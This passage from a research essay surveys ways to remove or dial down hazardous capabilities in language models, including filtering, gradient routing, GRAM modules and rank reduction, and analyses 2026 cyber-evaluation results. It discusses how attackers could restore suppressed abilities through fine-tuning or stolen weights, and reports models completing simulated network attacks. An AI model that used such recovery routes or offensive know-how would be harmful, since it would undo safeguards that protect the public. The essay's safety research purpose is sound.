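The other reply is that this weakness can be useful. A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could keep the dual-use material in a separate database and connect it only for users it trusts. Those users would get much of the benefit, while everyone else would get a model that lacks the knowledge. This works only while the company controls the servers and outsiders can't get the same material elsewhere.

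Rathi and Radford also accept that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that slipped through the filter or that a search tool supplied. They expect filtering to help even then, because a model without background knowledge of the subject would have to reason about it at length before answering, which would give a safeguard classifier much more text in which to detect the danger. This benefit depends on someone monitoring the reasoning, which the developer of an open-weight model usually cannot do.

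Writing on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien says that his own method, filtering, is not enough by itself to make open-weight models safe, and he worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable. He thinks a robust solution would have to stop a model from reasoning about the dangerous subject in context as well as from learning it, and that finding one will take new science rather than larger versions of known techniques.

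## Putting a capability in a part that can be turned down

Filtering and unlearning both produce a model with one fixed set of capabilities. A developer who wants a hazardous capability at full strength in one setting and weak in another needs a group of weights that carries that capability and little else, so that weakening those weights weakens the capability. Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such groups. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, argue that one component of a language model may contribute to several capabilities, and that one capability may depend on many components. Several research teams have therefore tried to choose in advance which part of a model will store a subject, and to enforce that choice during training.

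### Routing the gradient

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's position separately. In a training step, the text runs forward through the blocks, and the training program measures the loss at the end. It then works backwards through the blocks to find the gradient for every weight, so every example can normally change every weight.

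*Gradient Routing* (Alex Cloud and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. In most of the paper's applications, the mask contains only ones, which let a gradient through, and zeros, which stop it. When a developer routes virology to one region of the network, virology texts can change only the weights in that region, although the rest of the network still helps to predict those texts. After training, the developer can ablate the region by setting its weights to zero.

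In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradient Routing*, one of the researchers acknowledged that routing and ablation in the early version had greatly hurt the performance of a small model trained on children's stories. The researcher expected better results from masking the gradients of the weights instead of those of the activations.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, took that route and called the result selective gradient masking. Backpropagation, the backward pass, has to go through the activations to reach earlier layers, so blocking it there also distorts the updates of other weights. Selective gradient masking calculates all the gradients as usual and then discards those for weights outside the reserved region. It treats a text according to its label:

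| Label on the text | Weights that help to predict it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Target domain | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Other subjects | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| None | All | All |

The training in the middle row prepares the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights, so that ablating them later does little harm. The bottom row is for documents that a classifier cannot classify with confidence.

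### Learning from text that nobody labelled

A filter that misses a dangerous document leaves it in the training data, where the model learns from it. Shilov and colleagues tested how much a model with reserved weights would learn from such documents. They trained a model of 64 million parameters on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP units in each block for Spanish, and withheld the labels from some of the Spanish text.

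With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million Spanish tokens could change any weight. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. Shilov and colleagues divide the second number by the first and call the result leakage, which here is about 0.7%. For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Across models from 8 million to 64 million parameters, it fell as size increased.

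Leakage is probably low because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues named absorption. Training on labelled Spanish makes the reserved weights better at predicting Spanish. Those weights then contribute much of the model's prediction on unlabelled Spanish too, so the unlabelled text mostly changes them. Gradient measurements partly support this. Relative to their size, the reserved weights received much larger updates from Spanish than from English. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage unless the direction of the updates also matters.

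Absorption depends on the unlabelled text resembling the labelled text. In this experiment the two were similar because both came from the same collection of stories. A real classifier probably misses documents that look unusual, and the reserved weights might absorb those less well.

In a second, more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and used selective gradient masking to try to remove biology. They relied on topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier, so articles labelled as other subjects could still contain biology. They compared the method with a weak data filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. Selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. On the neighbouring subjects, its loss was between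 those of the two filtered models. The method also slowed the learning of general knowledge, as if about 5% of the training compute had been wasted.

Restoring the masked model's biology loss to normal took 92 million biology tokens of fine-tuning, the same as after strict filtering. It took 85 million after weak filtering and 13 million after RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations. The original corpus contained about 137 million biology tokens, so an attacker would have to give the masked model roughly two thirds as much biology as an ordinary model sees in its whole training. The small advantage over weak filtering may come partly from the masked model being slightly worse in general. A weakly filtered model that was stopped early to match its general loss recovered at about the same rate in the later stages.

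### GRAM: a core and its modules

Selective gradient masking reserves part of an existing network for one subject. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), the method of Roland and colleagues, add new parts for several. Beside the ordinary MLP in each block, which they call the core MLP, they place a small extra MLP for each dual-use domain. With four domains, the combined output is:

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + m₃ × module₃(x) + m₄ × module₄(x)

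Here x is the input to the MLP, and each m is a switch with the value 0 or 1. The label on the training data sets the switches, so the network does not learn which modules to use. The attention heads and everything else outside the modules belong to the core. The core and each module have separate optimisers, much as Glarou and Jaggi kept separate running averages for their suppression steps.

When a training batch contains virology papers, the core and the virology module run, and the other three modules stay off. The virology module always updates. The core updates with a set probability, one half in the main experiment, and otherwise contributes to the prediction without being updated. When a batch contains general text, the core runs and updates, and with probability 0.2, one randomly chosen module also runs and updates.

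Roland and colleagues varied the two probabilities in small models trained on children's stories and found that they prevent opposite kinds of failure. On the topics the model was supposed to keep, its compute ratio was 0.88 when the core never learned from the special topics and 1.04 when the core learned from all of them. But in the second case removal was nearly useless, because fine-tuning brought the ratio on the removed topics back to 0.97. A developer therefore has to accept some leakage into the core to get a more useful module.

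Randomly activating modules during training keeps general ability steady when modules are later turned on or off. Without random activation, the core scored 0.98 on general stories with every module off but only 0.87 with one module on. When a module was active in every general batch, the core came to depend on having one active, and its score dropped to 0.79 with all the modules off.

At run time, the operator turns on the permitted modules and leaves out the rest. Four modules give 16 combinations from one training run, whereas filtering would need a separate model for each.

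### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For their main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers, and code in Lisp, which is fairly rare and stood in for a company's private code. The general papers went through the same conversion to text as the specialist ones. Otherwise a model might have scored badly on virology merely because it had never seen a journal article.

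GRAM came close to separately filtered models on general text, on the domains it kept and on those it removed. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well as they did. Training GRAM took the same compute as one normal run, while training the five filtered models took five times as much. Roland and colleagues also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on forbidden text as uncertain as possible. It lowered the scores at first, but fine-tuning reversed most of the effect.

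The averages for the small story models show the same pattern. The numbers are compute ratios, so the first two columns should be high and the last two low.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
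| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the strongest alternative to GRAM. Developers train the core on filtered data, freeze it, and then fine-tune a small add-on, or adapter, for each domain. With one adapter switched on, LoRA did about as well as GRAM in the 800-million-parameter experiment. With all four on, it became worse at every domain, while GRAM's virology score held steady, even though GRAM had never been trained with all its modules running together. Roland and colleagues do not yet know why GRAM's modules combine more reliably. They also note that their setting, with little specialist data and a single pass over it, favours LoRA.

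Removing a module mostly affects the vocabulary of its subject. In a sentence about herpes virus, removing the virology module raised the loss on words such as "latency" and "viral" but barely affected the grammar. The researchers chose this sentence as an illustration, so it doesn't show how cleanly removal works on average.

### Larger models and missing labels

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three domains. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and for both methods the compute ratio on the removed domains fell as the models grew. The researchers suspect that a small model improves on, say, nuclear physics mainly by learning ordinary English, which the limited model also learns. A larger model goes on to learn the physics, which the limited model can't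 do.

If so, the ratio falls because the normal model improves faster, and the limited model may still be getting better in absolute terms. Suppose the ratio on cybersecurity were 0.8 at 50 million parameters and 0.5 at 5 billion. The larger limited model would match a normal 5-billion-parameter model halfway through training, after about 50 billion tokens. The smaller one would match a normal 50-million-parameter model after about 800 million tokens, 80% of its training. The larger limited model would have much more knowledge of cybersecurity despite its lower ratio. A developer who has promised to keep a hazard below a fixed level therefore can't rely on a falling compute ratio to show that the hazard is below that level.

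The fine-tuning results also improved with size, but the test became relatively easier to pass because the attacker always got the same half a million tokens. By the proportions of the training data, that is about 22% of what a normal 50-million-parameter model sees on one domain, and about 0.2% of what a 5-billion-parameter model sees. An attacker with a fixed supply of text would find it harder to restore the capability in the larger model, but the trend is little evidence about an attacker who can collect more. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining.

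The results for the two largest sizes each come from a single run, and the virology result at 5 billion parameters was too high. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in the training code. In the smaller GRAM runs, gradients from general text leaked into the modules and weakened them, and the researchers compensated by training the modules on three or four times as much specialist text. For the largest run, they stopped the leak but kept the extra text. In a check at 200 million parameters, stopping the leak raised GRAM's score on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed its score on removed ones. Details of the training code can evidently change a module's strength a lot, so a developer would have to measure it for every model.

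GRAM has a clearer advantage over filtering when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering had to treat the unlabelled text as general, so the filtered model learned from about 10 million tokens on each forbidden domain. GRAM ran and updated every part of the network on unlabelled text and relied on absorption to sort it. On the removed domains, GRAM's compute ratio was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, its ratio was 0.96, slightly below filtering's 0.99.

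To get this result, the researchers had to shrink the modules from 10% of the normal MLP's width to 1.25%, and they also trimmed the core. The ratio of 0.60 was also measured before any fine-tuning. Labels were removed without regard to content, so this test, like the Spanish one, doesn't show how GRAM would handle the unusual documents that a classifier is likely to miss.

### Turning a module partly down

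In all these experiments a module was either on or off. Roland and colleagues then took the finished 800-million-parameter models, kept three modules off and multiplied the output of the fourth by a number t between 0 and 1:

output = core(x) + t × module(x)

As t increased from 0 to 1, the compute ratio on the module's domain rose steadily from its ablated level to about 1 (0.98 for virology), while the ratio on general text stayed flat. This held for all four domains, and LoRA adapters behaved the same way.

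Some smoothness was inevitable, because the network's output is a continuous function of t. The ratio's steady rise is more interesting, because training had used only the values 0 and 1, and an intermediate value might have produced a model worse than either. As measured by loss, GRAM can therefore turn the capability down gradually.

Nobody has shown that lowering t makes a model gradually less dangerous. The experiment measured how well the model predicts specialist text, and a model of this size is too weak to provide much evidence about hazardous tasks. Even in a stronger model, success at a task could stay near zero over most of the range of t and then rise sharply over a small part of it, particularly if the task needs many consecutive correct steps. A harness that allows retries could shift that steep part to a lower t. To choose a setting with any confidence, a developer would have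 to measure success on the dangerous task itself at many values of t, with the best harness an attacker might use, and stay well below the steep part.

A partial setting is also useful only if the legitimate tasks in a domain need less of the module than the dangerous ones do. A model at t = 0.4 might be able to explain to a student how a vaccine works but fail to design an experiment. Or both abilities might weaken together, in which case the developer might as well switch the module off. The loss curves can't show which of these would happen.

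Setting t to zero on a company's server blocks the capability without removing it. The module stays in the files, so a thief who copies them can set t back to 1. Deleting the module before releasing the weights gives much stronger protection, close to that of a model that never learned the subject, except for whatever knowledge leaked into the core.

### Lowering the rank of a finished model

Developers have to plan for GRAM before pretraining starts. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) instead add an adjustable control to an existing model. They borrow the principle of least privilege from computer security, under which a user or program should have only the access it needs for its current task.

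Their dial acts on the rank of the weight matrices. A matrix turns a layer's input into its output, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which the output can vary. Rauba and colleagues rewrite a matrix W as a sum of r simple pieces, each a column bᵢ multiplied by a row aᵢ, and let the operator keep only the first g of them:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g, with g between 0 and r

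At g = r the sum approximately reproduces the original matrix, and at g = 0 the output is zero. Every output direction available to a layer at one setting of g is also available at all higher settings. This is mathematically guaranteed, but the guarantee doesn't cover which tasks the model can do at a given g.

Cutting an ordinary model's matrices this way ruins the model, so the researchers fine-tune the pieces first. In each step, they train the model at full rank and at one randomly chosen lower rank. Prediction then gets worse only gradually as the rank falls.

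They tested the dial on true-or-false puzzles: whether a string of brackets balances, which of two strings is longer, and whether one string contains another. At full rank, all three models were right at least 99% of the time. The table shows their accuracy at one sixteenth of full rank.

| Model | Balanced brackets | Length comparison | Contains substring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 92% | 71% | 78% |
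| Pythia-1B | 87% | 96% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98% | 96% | 97% |

The same cut in rank that makes Qwen fairly unreliable at comparing lengths hardly affects Llama. So a given rank doesn't correspond to the same level of ability in different models, or even on different tasks in the same model. Low rank did hurt performance on hard puzzles much more than on easy ones, which is how a partial setting needs to behave. But the harder puzzles were longer strings of brackets, which are a poor guide to whether dangerous biology is "harder" than useful biology in the relevant sense.

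Lowering the rank everywhere weakens the whole model. To suppress one subject, Rauba and colleagues looked for matrices whose rank mattered more for that subject than for others. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on about a billion tokens and tested it on exam questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. Most single reductions had a negligible effect, but a few lowered the score in particular subjects. A search program then tried combinations of reductions. It scored each combination higher for low accuracy on the target subjects and high accuracy on the others, and heavily penalized it if any other subject lost more than one percentage point.

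The search found settings that suppressed chemistry alone, and others that suppressed both chemistry and biology. Rauba and colleagues describe the side effects as "no degradation" in one place and as limited collateral damage in another. The second description seems safer, because the search allowed small losses by design and did not penalize a drop in any ability missing from its list of protected subjects.

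They also tested whether low rank removes an ability or only hides it. They instructed Pythia-1B to ignore the bracket puzzles and write a poem about the moon, then trained a simple classifier to read the correct answers from the model's internal activity. At high rank the classifier succeeded, so the model had computed the answers without outputting them. At very low rank the classifier did little better than guessing, but the model could also no longer solve the puzzles when prompted normally. The test shows that a severe rank reduction across the whole model destroys the computation. It does not show whether the selective settings for chemistry do the same.

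Fine-tuning would be a harder test. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may be able to use it, or carefully adapted prompts, to recover suppressed capabilities. As with a GRAM module, anyone who controls the full weights can simply turn the capability back up.

A program can also use their dial for efficiency, by starting each request at the lowest rank and raising it whenever the model is unsure of its answer. On the substring puzzles, this kept Qwen's accuracy at about 90% with an average rank of 178 out of 896. The method is less suited to safety, because a model is likely to be unsure of its answer to a difficult question about weapons, and the program would respond by giving it more ability. A safety system would need some other signal, such as who is asking or what the request is for.

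### Subjects, skills and later training

The evidence for GRAM so far comes from the team that designed it, and Cloud is a co-author of all three papers on gradient routing described here. Roland and colleagues mention a concurrent method by Ghosal and colleagues that also confines knowledge to removable parameters. But that method targets individual facts at a single model size, so it isn't a test of GRAM's results on whole subjects.

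Their largest model has 5 billion parameters, and they don't know whether the trends continue at the scale of commercial systems. They also don't know whether instruction fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which commercial models undergo extensively, would strengthen or weaken GRAM's separation between core and modules. If some of that training covered virology and updated the core, for example, the core might learn part of what the module was meant to hold. A developer could use routing in these later stages too, but nobody has reported trying it.

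A harder problem is that GRAM divides a model by subject, because its labels describe where a text came from. The cybersecurity module was trained on research papers about security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, which are useful to both defenders and attackers. Nearly all the ordinary program code was used to train the core, which could learn from it much of what a model needs to find and exploit flaws. Turning down the module would therefore not reproduce the Firefox pattern, in which Claude was good at finding bugs but poor at exploiting them. To reproduce it, a developer would need training text that teaches exploitation without teaching discovery.

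## Whether a dangerous skill can be separated from general ability

To write an exploit, a person has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program uses memory, debug, and keep going after many failed attempts. Programmers do all of this in ordinary work. If exploitation needs little beyond these skills, a developer could remove every security paper from the training data and still end up with a model that can learn to attack programs. The general form of this worry is an argument in four steps:

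1. Some dangerous skills are combinations of general skills.
2. Users want the general skills, so developers will keep and improve them.
3. A system that has the general skills can combine them into the dangerous one.
4. So the dangerous skill will return as general ability grows, even if a developer removes it now.

The argument applies only to some dangerous skills, so it is incomplete without a way to identify them. It also doesn't establish how soon a removed skill would return. Removing a skill for ten years would give people time to prepare defences, but removing it only until the next model would hardly be worth the effort.

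### Missing facts and missing skills

A developer can most easily keep a model from learning facts that people can get only by looking them up or running an experiment. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data scored at chance on questions about biological threats. Better reasoning alone would not have let those models work out the result of an experiment that was missing from their training data.

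Software is different because the target contains much of the information an attacker needs. A model can read the source code, run the program and see whether it crashes. Even if it has never read about a type of flaw, it may find an example and work out how the flaw behaves.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, thinks that skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerges as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder. AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete a simulated multi-stage attack on a company network, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The two results fit AISI's explanation, but they would also fit if both companies had trained their models heavily on security tasks. Anthropic similarly thinks the cyber skills of its smaller model Claude Sonnet 5 probably come from general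 capabilities.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. Withholding documents might keep a model below the lower threshold, but the higher one depends more on research judgement.

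Opus 5 did about as well on automated biology tests as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Anthropic cites other evidence that Mythos 5 is stronger in this area, and concludes that Opus 5 is below the higher threshold. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company says it expects the most serious biological risks to come from long-running autonomous research, which Opus 5 still does poorly. Running a long project is a general skill that customers pay for, and filtering biology papers out of the training data would do little to limit it.

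### Do the parts produce the whole?

An AI model might have every component of a dangerous skill and still fail to combine them. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) describes a mathematical model of learning in which skills form levels. A system acquires a skill only after learning all its prerequisite skills one level down and at least one associated concept. The system can combine two skills only if they occur together often enough in the training data, and more advanced skills must occur together more often.

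If language models learn in this way, the dangerous skill requires general skills plus one more concept, which a developer could try to withhold. One concept is very little to withhold, though, and the theory assumes these conditions rather than showing that they hold in real models.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested how networks learn a combined skill in an artificial task. The input has 64 task bits and four control bits, and each control bit is assigned its own four task bits. When one control bit is on, the network must give the parity of its four task bits, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even. When all four control bits are on, the network must give the parity of all 16 assigned bits, which can be worked out from the four separate parities.

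The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the simple tasks and the combined one. Of these, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, most within 200 million. They trained another 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

One likely reason is that there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has already learned the four small parities only has to combine their four results. Networks with two hidden layers also learned the combined task more reliably and much faster than networks with one, probably because the second layer could reuse what the first had computed.

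This result supports a weaker version of the third step. The general skills made the combined skill much easier to learn, but the networks' training still included examples of the combined task. The experiment doesn't show that a network trained only on the simple tasks would combine them without such examples.

Even the weaker version is a problem for a developer, because an attacker could supply the missing examples by fine-tuning the model on old exploits, or have the model produce its own by trial and error in a harness that reports each success. Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is contrived and that real tasks may not show such strong effects. They point out that self-driving cars work without training on a broad corpus of text.

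### Opus 4.7: an attempt to reduce cyber ability in training

Anthropic's 2026 releases are the closest thing to a test of the whole argument on commercial models. In April, the company restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities. About a week later, on 16 April, it released the less capable Opus 4.7 to everyone. Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, reported this as a claim that new techniques had reduced the model's cyber abilities. But in the quoted sentence Anthropic said only that it had experimented, and gave neither the method nor the result.

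The most widely quoted evidence comes from CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known vulnerability in real open-source software, given a general description of it. Opus 4.7 succeeded on the first attempt in 73.1% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 83.1%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7's predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 73.8% in the comparison chart published at the launch of Opus 4.7.

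Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, down from 73.8% for Opus 4.6, a difference of about 11 tasks. Two runs of the same model could plausibly differ by that much, so the scores provide almost no evidence that Opus 4.7 was worse in absolute terms.

Opus 4.7 was clearly better at programming, and a better programmer should normally be better at reproducing flaws. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model to be ahead of Opus 4.6 in general capabilities but similar in cyber capabilities. The flat score might therefore hide a real reduction. If the programming gains alone would have brought Opus 4.7 to 77%, the intervention removed about four points, but if they would have brought it to 73%, the intervention did nothing. Only a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the intervention could show which happened, and Anthropic has not published results for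 one.

CyberGym is also a poor test of whether a model's ability to exploit flaws has been reduced, because a model can pass by reproducing a flaw without turning it into an attack.

### Opus 4.8 and Opus 5: leaving out the practice

Anthropic took a simpler approach with its next two Opus models by deliberately not training them on cyber tasks. The models still improved at these tasks, and Anthropic attributes the gains in Opus 5 to greater general capability.

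Three of Anthropic's tests show where the gains were. The Firefox test is a larger version of the one Anthropic ran on Opus 4.6. The model gets five tries at each of 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, 250 tries in all. As before, the sandbox is off and a full exploit has to read and write a file. The model gets partial credit for gaining control of a register, a small storage slot in the processor.

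In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find a flaw and then exploit it. It receives about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects, with no hints about where the flaws are. Scores run from 0.2 for a memory crash to 1.0 for a control-flow hijack, where the attacker decides which instructions the program runs next.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, and divides exploitation into 16 stages. The table gives the average number of stages reached, with the harness prompting a model to continue if it stops early. Anthropic ran all these tests with its safeguards off.

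| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: full exploits | 1.2% | 8.8% | 52.4% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| Firefox: full or partial | 35.2% | 68.8% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 90.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any score | not reported | 38.5% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full hijacks | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: average stages of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 10.14 | 9.90 | 10.80 |

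The rate of full Firefox exploits rose from 1.2% to 52.4% across three model releases between April and July, a span of 99 days. This is the best evidence for the argument's conclusion, because Anthropic had tried to hold back cyber ability in the first model and had left cyber tasks out of the training of the other two.

Opus 5 also nearly matched or slightly exceeded Mythos Preview on three of the five rows. So a model without cyber training had reached a similar level on some of the same tests about fifteen weeks after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for its cyber abilities. The ExploitBench settings changed between the two system cards, but this probably mattered little, because Opus 4.8 scored 5.45 under the old settings and 5.56 under the new ones.

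Some of the rise may come from published information. Opus 5's training data extends to May 2026, after Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws, so it may include descriptions of those flaws. This explains the OSS-Fuzz result less well, since the model had to find flaws in fully patched software.

### How large is the gap between finding and exploiting?

Anthropic describes Opus 5 as almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but substantially behind at exploiting them. This repeats the Firefox pattern in a much stronger model. It appears to contradict the argument that general ability brings back the whole skill, because finding and exploiting should then return together.

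The evidence that the two models are similarly good at finding bugs comes mainly from OSS-Fuzz, where they scored on 79.4% and 80% of targets. Anthropic also counts the Firefox results as evidence of this, because the models' rates of full or partial success are close. But the testers give each model the crashes, so partial success measures the early stages of exploiting a bug rather than finding one.

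The Firefox test provides the strongest evidence on exploiting. Opus 5 produced full exploits in 60% of the attempts where it made any progress, and Mythos 5 did so in 98%. The OSS-Fuzz comparison of 4 hijacks with 13 is based on very small numbers. If both models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

The gap is much smaller on ExploitBench. Opus 5 reached 94% as many stages as Mythos 5 and produced 75% as many complete exploits (99 against 132). The effect of a small deficit at each stage grows with the number of stages, as in the ten-step attack discussed earlier, so Opus 5 may just be slightly less reliable at everything rather than lacking a particular exploitation skill. If so, a better harness or a modest increase in general ability would close much of the gap.

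Exploit development is also only one way to cause harm. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company and industrial networks, allowing 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed the whole attack on a company network called "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as the two Mythos models. On a similar network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, although it completed fewer steps on average than they did. It failed to complete an attack on an industrial control system, which only Mythos Preview has managed.

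AISI concluded that all three models were similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks once inside. The simulated networks contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker probably had less need to develop difficult new exploits. They also had no human defenders, which made them easier to attack than many real networks. Still, the result shows that a model can be well behind at writing browser exploits yet match the leaders at another kind of attack.

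CyScenarioBench, the other test of long operations, gave a different result for how far Opus 5 is behind Mythos 5. The security company Irregular designed it to measure whether a model can plan and carry out an operation with many dependent stages. Opus 5 solved 33.7% of the challenges, compared with 24.4% for Opus 4.8 and 47.0% for Mythos 5.

In September, Anthropic reported that its newer Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost every cyber test in its system card. This widened the gap but did not make Opus 5 less dangerous.

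### Why the releases are not controlled experiments

If the gap in exploitation between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is real, leaving out cyber training may have caused it, or Mythos 5 may be better at the hardest tasks of every kind.

Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on many general tests, which supports the training explanation. Anthropic considers the two comparable at AI research, and Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on several research tasks, including writing faster code for a processor. If the two models have about equal general ability but Opus 5 is worse at exploitation, it probably lacks something specific to exploitation. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the model's weaker offensive ability partly to the omitted training.

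But Opus 5 also trailed Mythos 5 on other difficult tasks. When Anthropic asked the models to write a new compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, Opus 5 passed 81% of the complex tests and Mythos 5 passed 85%. Like exploitation, writing a compiler requires close attention to how code runs on a machine. Anthropic also considers Mythos 5 stronger at biology research, and did not say in its announcement that it had deliberately left out biology training. A difference in general ability on the hardest tasks would explain the gaps in both subjects.

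It is also unclear how much Anthropic left out of training. It says that it did not train Opus 5 on cybersecurity *tasks*, which most naturally means that the model did not practise them. It does not claim to have removed text about security from pretraining, which may have included thousands of accounts of how people wrote exploits. Opus 5's progress therefore doesn't show that general ability can bring back a skill without any help from the training data. The releases are evidence about omitting practice, which is a much weaker measure than the filtering discussed earlier.

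To tell the explanations apart, a developer would have to train two models that were identical except for the reduction, then test both on ordinary programming, finding flaws, and exploiting flaws. Fine-tuning both on the same small set of exploits would show how easily the limited model could catch up. The developer would also have to repeat the comparison at several model sizes because, if the argument is right, the difference should shrink as general ability grows. Roland and colleagues did something like this with research papers on cybersecurity, but their models were too small to write serious exploits.

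Until somebody publishes such a comparison, we can conclude from the releases only that leaving out cyber practice did not stop cyber ability from rising quickly, and that it may have slowed the growth of exploitation ability. The length of any delay is unknown, but Opus 5's scores make a delay of more than a few model generations seem unlikely.

### Building a model without the general skills

The second step of the argument assumes that developers will keep the general skills. A developer could instead build a system that does one useful job and lacks most other abilities. For example, a model that helps doctors write letters doesn't need to be able to debug programs.

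Michaud and colleagues note that today's strongest systems in any domain are usually general ones. Even specialised models tend to be fine-tuned general models. Their parity experiment suggests one reason for this. A network may need broad training to learn a hard narrow skill at all. In that case, the developer would have to train a general model first and narrow it afterwards.

Separating a dangerous skill from general ability would be easy if each skill occupied its own group of neurons. The developer could delete every group except those for the wanted skills, a technique called pruning. But a network may need to represent more features than it has neurons, which it can do by storing each feature as a pattern across many neurons. Each neuron then contributes to several unrelated features, and ordinary training doesn't reward the network for keeping them separate.

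Michaud and colleagues pruned networks that had learned two families of parity tasks, trying to keep one family and remove the other. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the loss on the wanted family, and deleted the neurons that mattered least. They pruned as far as they could while still being able to restore the wanted family with brief retraining, but they could often restore some of the unwanted family too. The results varied greatly with the networks' random starting weights, and in some networks the unwanted skill did disappear.

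They got a cleaner result by training the network further on the wanted task with an added penalty, called the group lasso:

training objective = loss on the wanted task + λ × (sum over neurons of the size of each neuron's weights)

A neuron's size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights going into and out of it, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty drives all the weights of some neurons to nearly zero, so those neurons can be removed without much loss. After this training, the researchers could not recover the unwanted family at any level of pruning.

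That is encouraging, but the two families used different input bits and shared no component skills, whereas exploitation and debugging share many. An experiment closer to that case would keep the four simple parities and delete only the ability to combine them, but Michaud and colleagues' main experiments don't include one. Even if the deletion worked, the network would still have the component skills and could use them to learn the combined task again.

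They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to keep its ability to predict Python code. After some retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing the ones that seemed to matter least for Python, so their method found no distinct set of Python neurons to preserve. They acknowledge that their method was simple and that a better one might succeed.

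Pruning followed by retraining was still a more efficient way to make a small Python model than training one from scratch or distilling one from a larger model. But the researchers did not check which other abilities the pruned model had lost, so the result does not show that a small specialist is safe. A Python specialist would also keep the programming skills that exploitation depends on, and the developer would still have to protect the original general model from theft.

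Michaud and colleagues leave open what general ability consists of. If it is a large collection of separate, task-specific mechanisms, developers should in principle be able to copy the ones they want into a smaller model. If it comes from a single algorithm that the model applies to everything, it may be very hard to build a narrow system as strong as a general one.

### Bounded services and the pressure towards general agents

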